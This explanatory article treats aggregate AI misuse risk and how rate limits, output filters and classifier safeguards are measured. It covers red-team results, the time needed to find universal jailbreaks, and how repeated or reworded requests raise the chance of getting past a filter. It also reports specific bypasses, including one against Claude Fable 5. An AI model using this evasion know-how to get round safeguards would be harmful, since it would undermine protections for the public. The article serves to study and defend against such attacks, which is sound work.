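# Aggregate misuse risk under per-user rate limits and output filters

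## User limits, output filters and the basic risk calculation

Aggregate misuse risk is the total risk that people will cause harm with an artificial intelligence (AI) model, across all its users over a stated period. It differs from the risk of a single exchange mainly because of scale. A model that returned something dangerous once in a million messages would pass almost any test a developer could run by hand. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, received 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. At that volume, the same failure rate would produce 18,000 dangerous responses a week.

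A company that runs a model on its own servers can lower total misuse risk in two broad ways. It can restrict use, by admitting fewer people or allowing each fewer requests, and it can check the model's outputs and withhold any that look harmful. Both depend on users having to go through the company to reach the model. Clifford notes in *Preventing AI Misuse*, an overview for policymakers, that once a developer has published a model for download, users can often disable a filter by changing a few lines of code.

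### The controls

An output filter is an automated check that blocks a response, or the request behind it, when it looks harmful. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a fake bank email asking customers for their passwords. The model drafts the email, a separate program classifies the draft as fraud, and the person sees an error notice instead. Providers can also check requests before they reach the model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that uses one classifier to screen every incoming request and a second to examine the request and the answer together.

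Refusals come from the model itself. Developers train it on examples of requests it should decline, so it can turn down the request for the bank email without a separate program. OpenAI trained GPT-4 this way to reject requests for prohibited content, including cyberattack instructions. Refusals and filters also block some legitimate requests, and the share of legitimate requests they block is the false-positive rate.

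A rate limit is the maximum number of requests that one account may make in a given time. OpenAI's developer guide, *Rate limits*, gives limits in requests per minute, requests per day and several other units. A program limited to 60 requests a minute receives an error on the 61st and has to wait.

A provider can also limit the number of people it admits, commonly through a waiting list for a new product. GPT-3 began as a private beta, as OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) recounts, and the company ended the waiting list after it had gained confidence in its ability to detect and respond to misuse.

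A ban withdraws an account's access after a violation. A user who repeatedly triggers the filter may receive a warning first. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. It received 398,000 appeals in the same period and overturned 42,000 bans.

*Deployment Corrections* (2023), a paper on what developers should do when a released model turns out to be dangerous, lists most of these measures as tools that a company can combine. "Usage cap" here means any limit on total use, whether on users, accounts or requests per account.

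### People, accounts, requests and harmful attempts

A calculation of total harm has to distinguish people, accounts, requests and harmful attempts, because the controls act on different ones. A ban closes an account, a rate limit caps the number of requests, and a filter matters only for harmful attempts.

One person can hold several accounts. In June 2025, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user who went on to kill eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. According to AP's *OpenAI says Canada mass shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026), the company discovered her second account only after the police released her name.

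One account can also serve many people. OpenAI sets its developer rate limits per organisation or project, not per user, so all the customers of a firm that builds an app on the model share one allowance. OpenAI therefore advises such firms to set a usage limit for each customer, and to consider a hard cap or manual review for anyone who exceeds it. In this setting, "user" can mean either the app's developer or the person typing into it.

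Published enforcement totals are hard to use in a risk calculation. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, compared with the 1.45 million that Anthropic (2026) reported in January for the preceding half-year. Neither total counts the people behind the accounts. The totals also do not measure how many of those people wanted harmful help, because Anthropic bans accounts for breaching its terms of service and for use from unsupported regions as well.

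A harmful attempt is a single request for harmful help. If the filter blocks a question and the person rephrases it and sends it again, that makes two harmful attempts. Clymer and colleagues use "misuse attempt" to mean a project on which a novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. One such project could contain hundreds of harmful attempts, so using a count of one in a formula built for the other will give a meaningless result.

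### The basic formula

The simplest estimate of aggregate risk is a multiplication:

**expected harmful outputs = users × share who misuse × harmful attempts each × miss rate**

The miss rate is the share of harmful attempts that produce a delivered harmful output despite every per-output safeguard, including the model's refusals and the output filter. Testers estimate it by attacking the system themselves. Multiplying the number of harmful attempts in a period by the miss rate and the average harm per delivered harmful output gives the expected harm for that period, meaning the average over many comparable periods.

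As an example with invented numbers, suppose a service has one million users in a month and 0.1% of them, or 1,000 people, misuse it. If each makes 20 harmful attempts, the total is 20,000. If the safeguards miss 1% of these, the expected number of harmful outputs is 200.

Estimating the harm from a number of outputs requires a figure for the damage each one does. *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, offers a rough guess for cybercrime: a provider that wants to keep the damage below $100 million might need to keep cybercrime queries below about 100,000. That implies around $1,000 of damage per query, and at that rate the 200 outputs would do $200,000 of damage a month.

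Now suppose the provider admits only 10,000 people, with the same habits. Ten of them misuse the model, making 200 harmful attempts in total. Even if the provider removed every safeguard and all 200 attempts succeeded, there would again be 200 harmful outputs.

| Illustrative figures for one month | Open service with safeguards | Capped service with safeguards | Capped service without safeguards |
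|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| People who misuse it | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Harmful attempts | 20,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Miss rate | 1% | 1% | 100% |
| Expected harmful outputs | 200 | 2 | 200 |

Because the formula multiplies its factors, a hundredfold cut in users exactly offsets a hundredfold rise in the filter's miss rate. A small enough service therefore appears not to need a filter. The central question about usage caps is whether a provider that limits use can accept a weaker filter, or none, without leaving the public worse off. The answer depends on whether the other factors stay the same when the provider changes one of them. They stay the same in the example only because it assumes "the same habits".

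The published model of Clymer and colleagues has a similar structure. It multiplies the number of attempts per year by the damage from each success and by the probability of success, averaged over the time that people are willing to spend. Success in their model means causing harm, whereas the basic formula counts delivered outputs. Their model also subtracts the risk that would exist if nobody had deployed the AI assistant, which the basic formula does not do. Some of the 200 outputs in the example might go to people who would have found the same help elsewhere.

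### When a limit binds

In the formula, a rate limit lowers the number of harmful attempts each person makes only if the limit is below the number that person wants to make. Economists call such a limit binding. In the illustrative example, every misuser wants to make 20 attempts a month. A limit of 100 requests a day lets each of them make all 20 in a single day, so the expected number of harmful outputs stays at 200. A binding limit of 5 requests a month would hold the 1,000 misusers to at most 5,000 attempts, and the expected number of harmful outputs would fall to 50.

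A limit that low would also restrict everyone else. Chatterji and colleagues report that 700 million users sent 18 billion messages a week, an average of about 26 each, or fewer than four a day. A limit of 100 a day would affect neither the average user nor a misuser who needs 20 requests. A limit of 5 a month would lock the average user out on the second day. A rate limit applied equally to everyone therefore cannot block misuse that takes few requests without also blocking ordinary use.

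The effect of a rate limit also depends, however, on how attempts are distributed among users. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 misusers want 5 attempts a month and the other 100 want 155, which still averages 20. A limit of 20 requests a month doesn't affect the 900, but it cuts the harmful attempts from 20,000 to 6,500, and the expected harmful outputs from 200 to 65, because most of the attempts came from the heavy users. Rate limits are therefore better suited to preventing misuse that requires many requests, such as spam, and OpenAI introduced them partly for that purpose.

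OpenAI at first expected people to use GPT-3 to write long misleading articles, as earlier influence operations had done by hand, so it capped the length of generated text. A pilot study then indicated that the cap had little effect on policy violations. OpenAI came to believe that the greater danger might be short posts that amplify misleading content, which a length cap does not prevent.

*Deployment Corrections* describes a hypothetical case in which a rate limit does constrain misuse. A company raises the number of prompts customers may send per hour. Programs that call the model repeatedly to carry out long tasks used to reach the limit and stop several minutes into each hour. They now run without interruption, and journalists soon find that a political group has used them for a destabilisation campaign against a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone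 except certain safety-critical customers. The hourly cap mattered because the misuse, like much of the legitimate use, needed a continuous stream of requests.

The same test applies to a cap on the number of users. A cap of two million has no effect if only one million people want to join the service.

### Expected harm and the chance of at least one event

The basic formula gives an average count, but for some harms the chance of at least one harmful event in the period is more useful. If each of *n* attempts succeeds independently with probability *p*, all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses a version in which each query has its own probability. The paper uses "aggregate risk" only for this chance, although the phrase can also mean expected harm.

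The expected number of harmful outputs and the chance of at least one are almost equal when *n* × *p* is far below one, but writers sometimes treat them as equal when it is not. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million probability of a harmful output. The paper correctly gives an average of one harmful output a day, but it also treats the chance of at least one as approximately equal to that average, which would make it a certainty. The chance is actually about 63%. About 37% of days have no harmful outputs, and days with two or more bring the average up to one.

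A usage cap can reduce the expected number of harmful outputs far more than it reduces the chance of at least one. In the illustrative example, the capped service that keeps its safeguards has 2 expected harmful outputs, compared with 200 for the open service, but the chance of at least one falls only from near certainty to about 87%. To bring that chance down to 1% with 200 harmful attempts, the provider would need a miss rate of about one in 20,000.

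The chance of at least one event also depends on whether failures happen separately or together, but the expected number of events does not. Suppose the 1% miss rate on the open service reflects a 1% chance each month that somebody finds a universal jailbreak, and that the safeguards otherwise hold. A universal jailbreak is a reusable way of phrasing requests that defeats the safeguards nearly every time, so there would be about 20,000 harmful outputs in one month out of 100 and none in the other 99. The average is still 200 a month, but the chance of at least one in a given month is 1% instead of nearly 100%.

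Expected harm works well for frequent, small harms such as spam or petty fraud, where 200 incidents are about a hundred times as bad as 2 and a provider can compare the total with the cost of preventing it. The chance of at least one event works better for rare, very large harms. Clifford observes that with sufficiently powerful models, even a single case of misuse, such as a user building a bioweapon, could be catastrophic. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths has the same expected toll as a thousand certain deaths, but a regulator might reasonably treat the two differently. The division is a matter of convenience, though, and Clymer and colleagues use expected damage to define their threshold even for large-scale harm.

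Redwood Research makes a similar distinction between types of harm in its essay, allowing roughly 100,000 queries for cybercrime but fewer than a few hundred for bioweapons. It also considers a case in which monitoring has a 99.4% chance of catching a would-be bioweapon builder before they get enough help, and acknowledges that one might get through if more than 200 people tried. With exactly 200 people and independent outcomes, the expected number who get through is 1.2, and the chance that at least one does is about 70%.

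## How the strength of an output filter is measured

The basic formula takes the miss rate as given. In practice, a provider partly chooses the miss rate by setting how readily its filter blocks, and then has to estimate it by testing. Different tests can give very different estimates for the same filter.

### The threshold

Most output filters contain a classifier, a program that scores each request or response for how likely it is to be harmful. The provider sets a threshold, and the filter blocks anything that scores above it. The scores of harmful and harmless material overlap, because a toxicology student and a poisoner may ask almost the same question. A lower threshold therefore catches more harmful attempts but also blocks more legitimate requests.

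The table shows three thresholds for the open service in the earlier example, which has one million users and 20,000 harmful attempts a month. The service receives 100 million requests a month in total. All the figures are invented.

| Illustrative threshold | Miss rate | False-positive rate | Harmful outputs a month | Legitimate requests blocked a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (blocks scores above 0.2) | 0.2% | 5% | 40 | 5 million |
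| Middle (blocks scores above 0.5) | 1% | 0.5% | 200 | 500,000 |
| Loose (blocks scores above 0.8) | 5% | 0.05% | 1,000 | 50,000 |

One filter is weaker than another if it misses a larger share of the same harmful attempts while the rest of the system stays the same. A provider can weaken its filter by raising the threshold, which also reduces false positives, or by using a worse classifier, which misses more harm at the same false-positive rate. A fall in the number of blocked requests could come from either a higher threshold or a better classifier, so it does not show whether the filter has become weaker.

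Developers often decide first how many false positives they can tolerate. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic set the thresholds for a filter against chemical-weapons questions. Anthropic limited the rise in false positives to half a percentage point on one public collection of conversations, set further limits on other test sets, and chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreak attempts within those limits.

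### Why most blocked requests are legitimate

At the middle threshold in the table, the filter catches 99% of harmful attempts and wrongly blocks one legitimate request in 200. But about 96% of the requests it blocks are legitimate (roughly 500,000, against 19,800 harmful ones). This is a base-rate effect, which arises here because only one request in 5,000 is harmful, so even a small error rate on legitimate requests produces far more blocks than the harmful attempts do. At the strict threshold, the legitimate share of blocked requests rises to 99.6%.

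The number of legitimate requests that a stricter filter blocks therefore grows with total use, while the number of harmful outputs it prevents grows with the number of harmful attempts. Moving from the loose threshold to the middle one prevents 800 harmful outputs and blocks another 450,000 legitimate requests, or about 560 for each output prevented. Moving from the middle threshold to the strict one prevents only 160 more harmful outputs and blocks another 4.5 million legitimate requests, or about 28,000 for each output prevented.

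Whether moving to the strict threshold is worthwhile depends on how much damage each harmful output does. Redwood Research's guess for cybercrime implied about $1,000 of damage per query. At that rate, the move is worthwhile only if a wrongly blocked request costs less than about 4 cents. If each harmful output did $1 million of damage, the move would be worthwhile at any cost below about $36.

If users' habits stay the same, capping their number reduces the harmful outputs prevented and the legitimate requests blocked by the same proportion. With 10,000 users instead of a million, the strict threshold prevents 1.6 extra harmful outputs a month and blocks 45,000 extra legitimate requests, which is still about 28,000 blocked requests for each harmful output prevented. The cap reduces total harm, but on this calculation it is not a reason to loosen the filter. A lower share of harmful requests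 would be a reason, and that is part of the case for lighter filters for approved users.

### The safety margin on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It gave a small group of vetted organisations Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic tuned Fable 5's safeguards cautiously, and they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. If one session in 1,000 involved misuse (an illustrative share) and the safeguards triggered in exactly 5% of sessions, at least 49 of every 50 triggered sessions would be legitimate.

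When a classifier triggered, the system sent the request to an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user. A legitimate user loses less from this kind of fallback than from a refusal, which makes a strict threshold easier to justify.

Some of the over-blocking was deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests near the boundary that are probably harmless but that the classifiers block anyway. The company made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, accepting more false positives to miss fewer harmful requests.

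For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories:

- prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware
- high-risk dual use, such as developing exploits, which professional security testers also do
- low-risk dual use, such as finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find
- benign use, such as debugging

The classifiers are meant to block everything in the first two categories, with a margin that also covers a large fraction of the low-risk requests and some benign ones.

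The margin also helps protect against jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that gets a request just past the boundary may reach only material that Anthropic considers low-risk. Anthropic says this was true of a bypass found by researchers at Amazon, who prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June. Anthropic withdrew the model until the government lifted the controls at the end of the month.

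Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. It nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. A filter's miss rate depends on what the tester counts as harmful. The Amazon finding was a miss if the tester counts everything the filter was set to block, but not if the tester counts only the most dangerous behaviours.

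A more capable model can justify a wider margin. Anthropic widened the margin again for Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, because the model was better at cyber tasks, but the company also began to let users look for vulnerabilities in source code.

The margin initially covered almost all of biology. Anthropic had previously blocked a narrow set of questions about bioweapons, but it was no longer confident that this was enough, partly because well-resourced groups might use the new model for dangerous research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of questions that triggered the fallback "sometimes comically" broad. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to delay general access to the model by weeks or months.

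On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced a retrained biology classifier. Its staff had rewritten the rules for permitted and restricted content, with detailed exceptions for harmless uses. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks to a less capable model fell by about 85%. Users should now see far fewer fallbacks on everyday questions about symptoms or lab results, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger them.

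That figure counts fallbacks, so it does not show whether the filter became weaker. Anthropic says the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but gives no miss rate for either version. The retraining may only have taught the classifier to recognise harmless questions, or the new version may also let through some harmful attempts that the old one would have blocked.

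The biology case also shows that a low average trigger rate can hide a heavy effect on one group of users. Fewer than 5% of all sessions triggered a safeguard in June, but a biologist could expect a fallback on almost any professional question.

### Fixed test sets

The simplest way to estimate a miss rate is to collect harmful prompts, run them through the system and count how many succeed. Sharma and colleagues assembled 5,681 jailbreak attempts of kinds kept out of the classifiers' training data. The model blocked 95% of them with the classifiers and 14% without. One of Anthropic's external partners tested Fable 5 with single-turn requests for help with cyberattacks, both plainly worded and combined with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. The model complied with none.

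Fixed sets are easy to rerun, so they are useful for comparing versions of a filter, but only very large ones can establish a very low miss rate. In the earlier example, a provider that wanted only a 1% chance of any harmful output from 200 attempts needed a miss rate of about one in 20,000. To support that figure with 95% confidence, a tester would need about 60,000 independent attempts with no successes.

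A larger difficulty is that people trying to get past a filter adapt to it. They notice what it blocks, change their approach and keep whatever works, so the test set does not represent the prompts they use. Suppose a filter stops 95 of 100 known phrasings, giving a measured miss rate of 5%. Someone who finds one of the other five and keeps using it faces a miss rate close to 100%. The test measures how common weak spots are among old prompts, but an attacker needs only one and is more likely to find it with every try.

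Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of prompts from an earlier round of human testing against an improved set of classifiers, and fewer succeeded. They cautioned that the result might not be representative, because the testers had written those prompts to defeat a different system.

### Tests against people trying to get through

Red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, comes closer to real misuse. Anthropic's research on Constitutional Classifiers relies heavily on it. The 2025 design used one classifier to check requests and another to check responses. The developers trained both on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. The response classifier updated its score as the model wrote, so it could stop an answer partway through.

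The developers invited 405 people to attack a prototype. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. Each could earn up to $15,000 for finding a single method that would extract answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They knew how the system was built, and for most of the programme they could revise a submission after learning which answers had passed. None of the 113 reports they submitted answered all ten questions in even half the detail of an unguarded model, though nine answered more than six.

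Many of the most successful reports scored well by exploiting weaknesses in the automated grader, and Sharma and colleagues believe that many of those answers were much less useful than their scores suggested. A bigger limitation is that the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so the result shows what an impractically strict filter can do. The later chemical-weapons version increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, but its 95% figure comes from the fixed test set.

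Human testers did break a more practical version. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a system with the same two-classifier design and a threshold set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of conversations. Testers found 13 "high-risk vulnerabilities", each a method that got the system to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions. The difference from the prototype's results is consistent with the threshold trade-off, but the classifiers and the questions had also changed.

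The successor systems use an "exchange classifier", which evaluates a response together with the request that prompted it. To save computation, the final version screens all traffic with a simple probe that reads the model's internal activations, then sends about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier.

| System | Production queries refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Computing cost (last generation = 100) |
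|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 |
| Final production system | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 |

The final system refused fewer queries than the last generation and had fewer vulnerabilities per query, which changing the threshold alone could not achieve. However, chance could account for much of the difference in vulnerability rates between the two systems. At the last generation's rate, 198,000 queries would have turned up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time.

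The measured strength of a filter also depends on who tests it. Participants in the reward programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but experts working outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

The rate of vulnerabilities per query measures how often testers discover a new method of getting past the filter. Once somebody has found a method, they can use it again on every later request, so treating this rate as the miss rate in the basic formula would badly understate the risk. For example, one vulnerability in 198,000 queries, applied to 20,000 harmful attempts, would give only about 0.1 harmful outputs a month.

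### Hours to a universal jailbreak

A third measure is the time a skilled person needs to find a universal jailbreak. This is part of the evasion cost, the time or money a person must spend to get harmful requests past the safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues report four universal jailbreaks for the last-generation system, which took an average of 27 hours each by the testers' own accounts. The only one they report for the first exchange classifier took 100 hours.

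The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published its most recent figures in December 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. The time to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. AISI still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

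The time needed to jailbreak a model varies greatly by subject. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), AISI's Xander Davies said that one model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for a narrow category of biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. A time measured for biology is therefore a poor guide to how well the same model resists requests for help with fraud. Davies attributed improvements in resistance to developers' effort and investment. More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak, and capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance.

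Fable 5 has no published time of this kind. An external bug bounty, which rewards people for reporting weaknesses, produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing before launch. AISI made progress towards one in brief initial testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document published with the model, concludes that breaking the cyber safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

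The 1,000 hours are a total across all participants. A hundred people working ten hours each would reach that total without anyone spending the 27 hours that a universal jailbreak of the older system took on average. The total is also weak evidence about determined criminals, who may have more time and more to gain than a bounty hunter.

SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that soon after Fable 5's release, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have broken it and posted screenshots of answers on sensitive subjects. Anthropic replied that he had only persuaded the model to continue past its own refusals, which does not disable the separate classifiers. It added that some of the answers came from other models and that the rest contained only publicly available information. Anthropic was judging its own product, but the distinction between refusals and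 classifiers matters for measurement, because a test that defeats one safeguard does not measure the whole system's miss rate.

The time taken to find a jailbreak also does not show how much harm it could do afterwards. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale that scores a cyber jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others can obtain it. If an expert publishes a method that took 100 hours to find, the next person may be able to copy it in minutes.

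Automation could also reduce the expert time needed to find a jailbreak. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The hours that human testers spent would be too high an estimate of the protection against an attacker with such a tool.

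## Repeated attempts against an imperfect filter

A miss rate describes a single attempt, but someone whose request is blocked can try again. Whether retrying helps depends on how the filter fails. Some failures are random, so the same request may get through on the tenth try. Others are fixed weaknesses that a person can exploit only by changing the request. A few can be exploited by everybody once one person has found a method that works.

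### The chance of at least one success

The formula given earlier for a whole service applies equally to one person who makes *n* tries, if every try has the same probability *p* of getting through:

**chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ**

If a filter misses 0.1% of attempts, a user has about a 1% chance of getting past it at least once in ten tries, a 9.5% chance in a hundred and a 63% chance in a thousand. A 50% chance takes 693 tries, which would take a week at a limit of 100 requests a day and about ten weeks at a limit of 10.

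As with the whole service, a cap does much less to lower this chance once success is likely. Reducing a person's tries from 100 to 10 cuts the chance by a factor of nearly ten, but reducing them from 10,000 to 1,000 lowers it only from near certainty to 63%.

Experiments, including tests by Angell and colleagues on models trained to refuse harmful requests, have confirmed that repeated sampling raises success rates. This happens because a language model's output is partly random, so one request can produce many different answers. A classifier normally gives the same text the same score, so a filter on requests will keep blocking an identical request, while a filter on responses scores a new text each time.

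### Random failures and fixed weak spots

The formula assumes that *p* is the same for every request. One filter might fail at random on 0.1% of tries, while another always fails on a particular 0.1% of requests and never on the rest. A tester who sends each of many requests once will measure a miss rate of 0.1% for both.

Consider two filters that each let through 0.1% of harmful requests, one failing at random on each attempt and the other always giving the same result for the same request. Someone who repeats one randomly chosen request a thousand times has a 63% chance of getting through the random filter at least once, but only a 0.1% chance of getting through the consistent one, because the request either works the first time or never works. If the person instead sends a thousand different requests chosen at random, the chance is 63% against both.

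Whether the filter's failures are random or fixed also affects how many people obtain something harmful, which matters most when one answer is all a person needs. In the earlier example, 1,000 misusers each make 20 attempts against a 1% miss rate, so the expected number of harmful outputs is 200. If the failures are random, about 182 of the 1,000 people get at least one harmful output. If the failures are fixed and each person keeps repeating one request, only about 10 people get a harmful output, and each of them gets it 20 times.

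Even if a filter's weak spots stay the same, it gives little protection against people who reword their requests. Angell and colleagues had a language model paraphrase 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to defeat any safeguard. The paraphrases often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. In one case it rose from about one in a million to 19%.

### Uneven failure probabilities

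Most systems probably lie between these two extremes, with some requests much more likely to get through than others. Statisticians often describe such variation with the Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Its two parameters, *a* and *b*, give it an average of *a* / (*a* + *b*). When *a* is small, most requests have a probability of getting through that is close to zero, and a few have a much higher one.

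The share of requests still blocked after *n* tries is the average of (1 − *p*)ⁿ over the distribution. For a Beta distribution, this average is

**Γ(*a* + *b*) Γ(*b* + *n*) / [Γ(*b*) Γ(*a* + *b* + *n*)]**

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. For large *n*, the expression is close to a constant times *n*⁻ᵃ.

The table compares three filters with the same 0.1% miss rate on a single try. The middle column uses invented parameters, *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 99.9.

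| Illustrative number of tries at each request | Requests that get through if all have a 0.1% chance | Requests that get through if chances follow the Beta distribution | Requests that get through if 0.1% always succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 21% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 37% | 0.1% |

The Beta column rises slowly because the remaining requests are increasingly hard to get through. After *n* tries, nearly every request with a per-try success probability well above 1/*n* has got through, so most of those still blocked have a probability below about 1/*n*. In a Beta distribution, the share of requests with probabilities that low is roughly proportional to *n*⁻ᵃ. With *a* = 0.1, each tenfold increase in tries gets only about a fifth of the still-blocked requests through.

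This explains a pattern that had puzzled researchers. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, examined earlier data on repeated jailbreak attempts against several leading models, using 159 harmful prompts. On any one prompt, the chance that every attempt had failed fell exponentially, as the simple formula predicts. Averaged over all the prompts, however, the decline followed a power law, meaning that it was proportional to *n* raised to a fixed negative power. (Strictly, the power law describes the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which is almost equal to the share still blocked once that share is small.)

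Schaeffer and colleagues proved that a power law appears when the distribution of single-try success probabilities has enough very small values, in a precise mathematical sense, and under mild conditions only then. One model in the data, a small version of Llama 3, did not follow the pattern. Every prompt eventually worked on it, so there were no very hard prompts to slow the rise in the average success rate. The researchers also suggest that power laws may be common partly because benchmark designers choose problems with a spread of difficulty, so real misuse need not follow one.

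The easiest requests account for most of the harm, although the hardest ones determine how slowly the remaining blocks fail under repeated attempts. In the illustrative Beta distribution, half of all requests have less than about a one in 170,000 chance of succeeding. If people tried every request once, the easiest tenth would produce about 80% of the harmful outputs. Jones and colleagues likewise observe that the risk from a deployed model is often concentrated in the few queries most likely to produce the harmful behaviour. A person who knows one of those queries needs very few tries, so a rate limit offers little protection in that case.

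Uneven probabilities also complicate testing. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), one attack method succeeded less often than another on a single try, but more often when each had 15 tries. A single-try miss rate may therefore rank two systems incorrectly, and a provider that allows 15 tries needs to know how its filter performs over 15 tries.

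Feng and colleagues found that a fairly small test can supply that figure. They made 100 tries at each of 159 harmful requests, fitted a Beta distribution to the results and predicted the share of requests that would succeed within 1,000 tries. Across 12 combinations of attack, model and automated judge, the prediction was off by an average of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which took each request's observed success rate as its true probability, was off by 12.04 points. It gives a request that failed 100 times no chance of succeeding, although many such requests would succeed with more tries.

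The fitted parameters apply only to the requests and attack methods tested, and the prediction covers only a tenfold increase in tries on those requests. A provider preparing to release a model has the harder problem of estimating how easily the worst of many untested requests will succeed.

### Forecasting the worst requests

A test set of 1,000 requests will probably not include the one request in 100,000 that works best. Jones and colleagues developed a method for this problem. From the highest probabilities in the test set, we may be able to estimate how fast the maximum rises as the number of requests grows.

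The method starts from the elicitation probability of each query, which is the chance that a randomly sampled answer to that query shows the behaviour in question. Two queries may both have produced nothing but refusals, yet one may have a one in a thousand chance of producing dangerous instructions and the other a one in a billion chance. The paper uses these probabilities to forecast three quantities:

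- worst-query risk, the highest elicitation probability among *n* queries
- behaviour frequency, the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold
- aggregate risk, the chance of at least one harmful output when the model answers each of the *n* queries once

Aggregate risk in this sense, 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ), can be high even when no single query works reliably. For example, 500,000 queries that each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful output would give a 99.3% chance of at least one.

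The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. The researchers convert each elicitation probability into a score, −log(−log *p*), which spreads out very small probabilities. They take the ten highest scores in the test set and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. For many distributions, these points lie close to a straight line. The researchers extend the line to a share of one in 100,000, read off the score there, and convert it back into a probability.

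The straight line means that −log *p* for the one-in-*n* query falls as a power of *n*. Suppose the one-in-100 query has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the one-in-1,000 query has 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter. If it keeps shrinking by a quarter with each tenfold increase in *n*, the probability will be 10⁻⁴·⁵, or about one in 32,000, for the one-in-10,000 query and about one in 2,400 for the one-in-100,000 query. A test in which every answer was harmless can therefore lead to a forecast of appreciable risk.

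To test the method on misuse, Jones and colleagues used requests for instructions on making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They had a language model write 100,000 queries for each substance, then split the queries into small sets for making forecasts and large sets for checking them. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, which had not been trained as assistants. In most experiments, they measured harm as the probability that the model would produce one specific sentence containing the instructions, because they could calculate this without sampling thousands of answers.

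When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% did. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, so a provider relying on a single forecast could be badly misled.

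Underestimating risk is more dangerous than overestimating it because it makes a model look safer than it is. The method underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Forecasts of aggregate risk used 1,000 queries to predict deployments of up to 500,000, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

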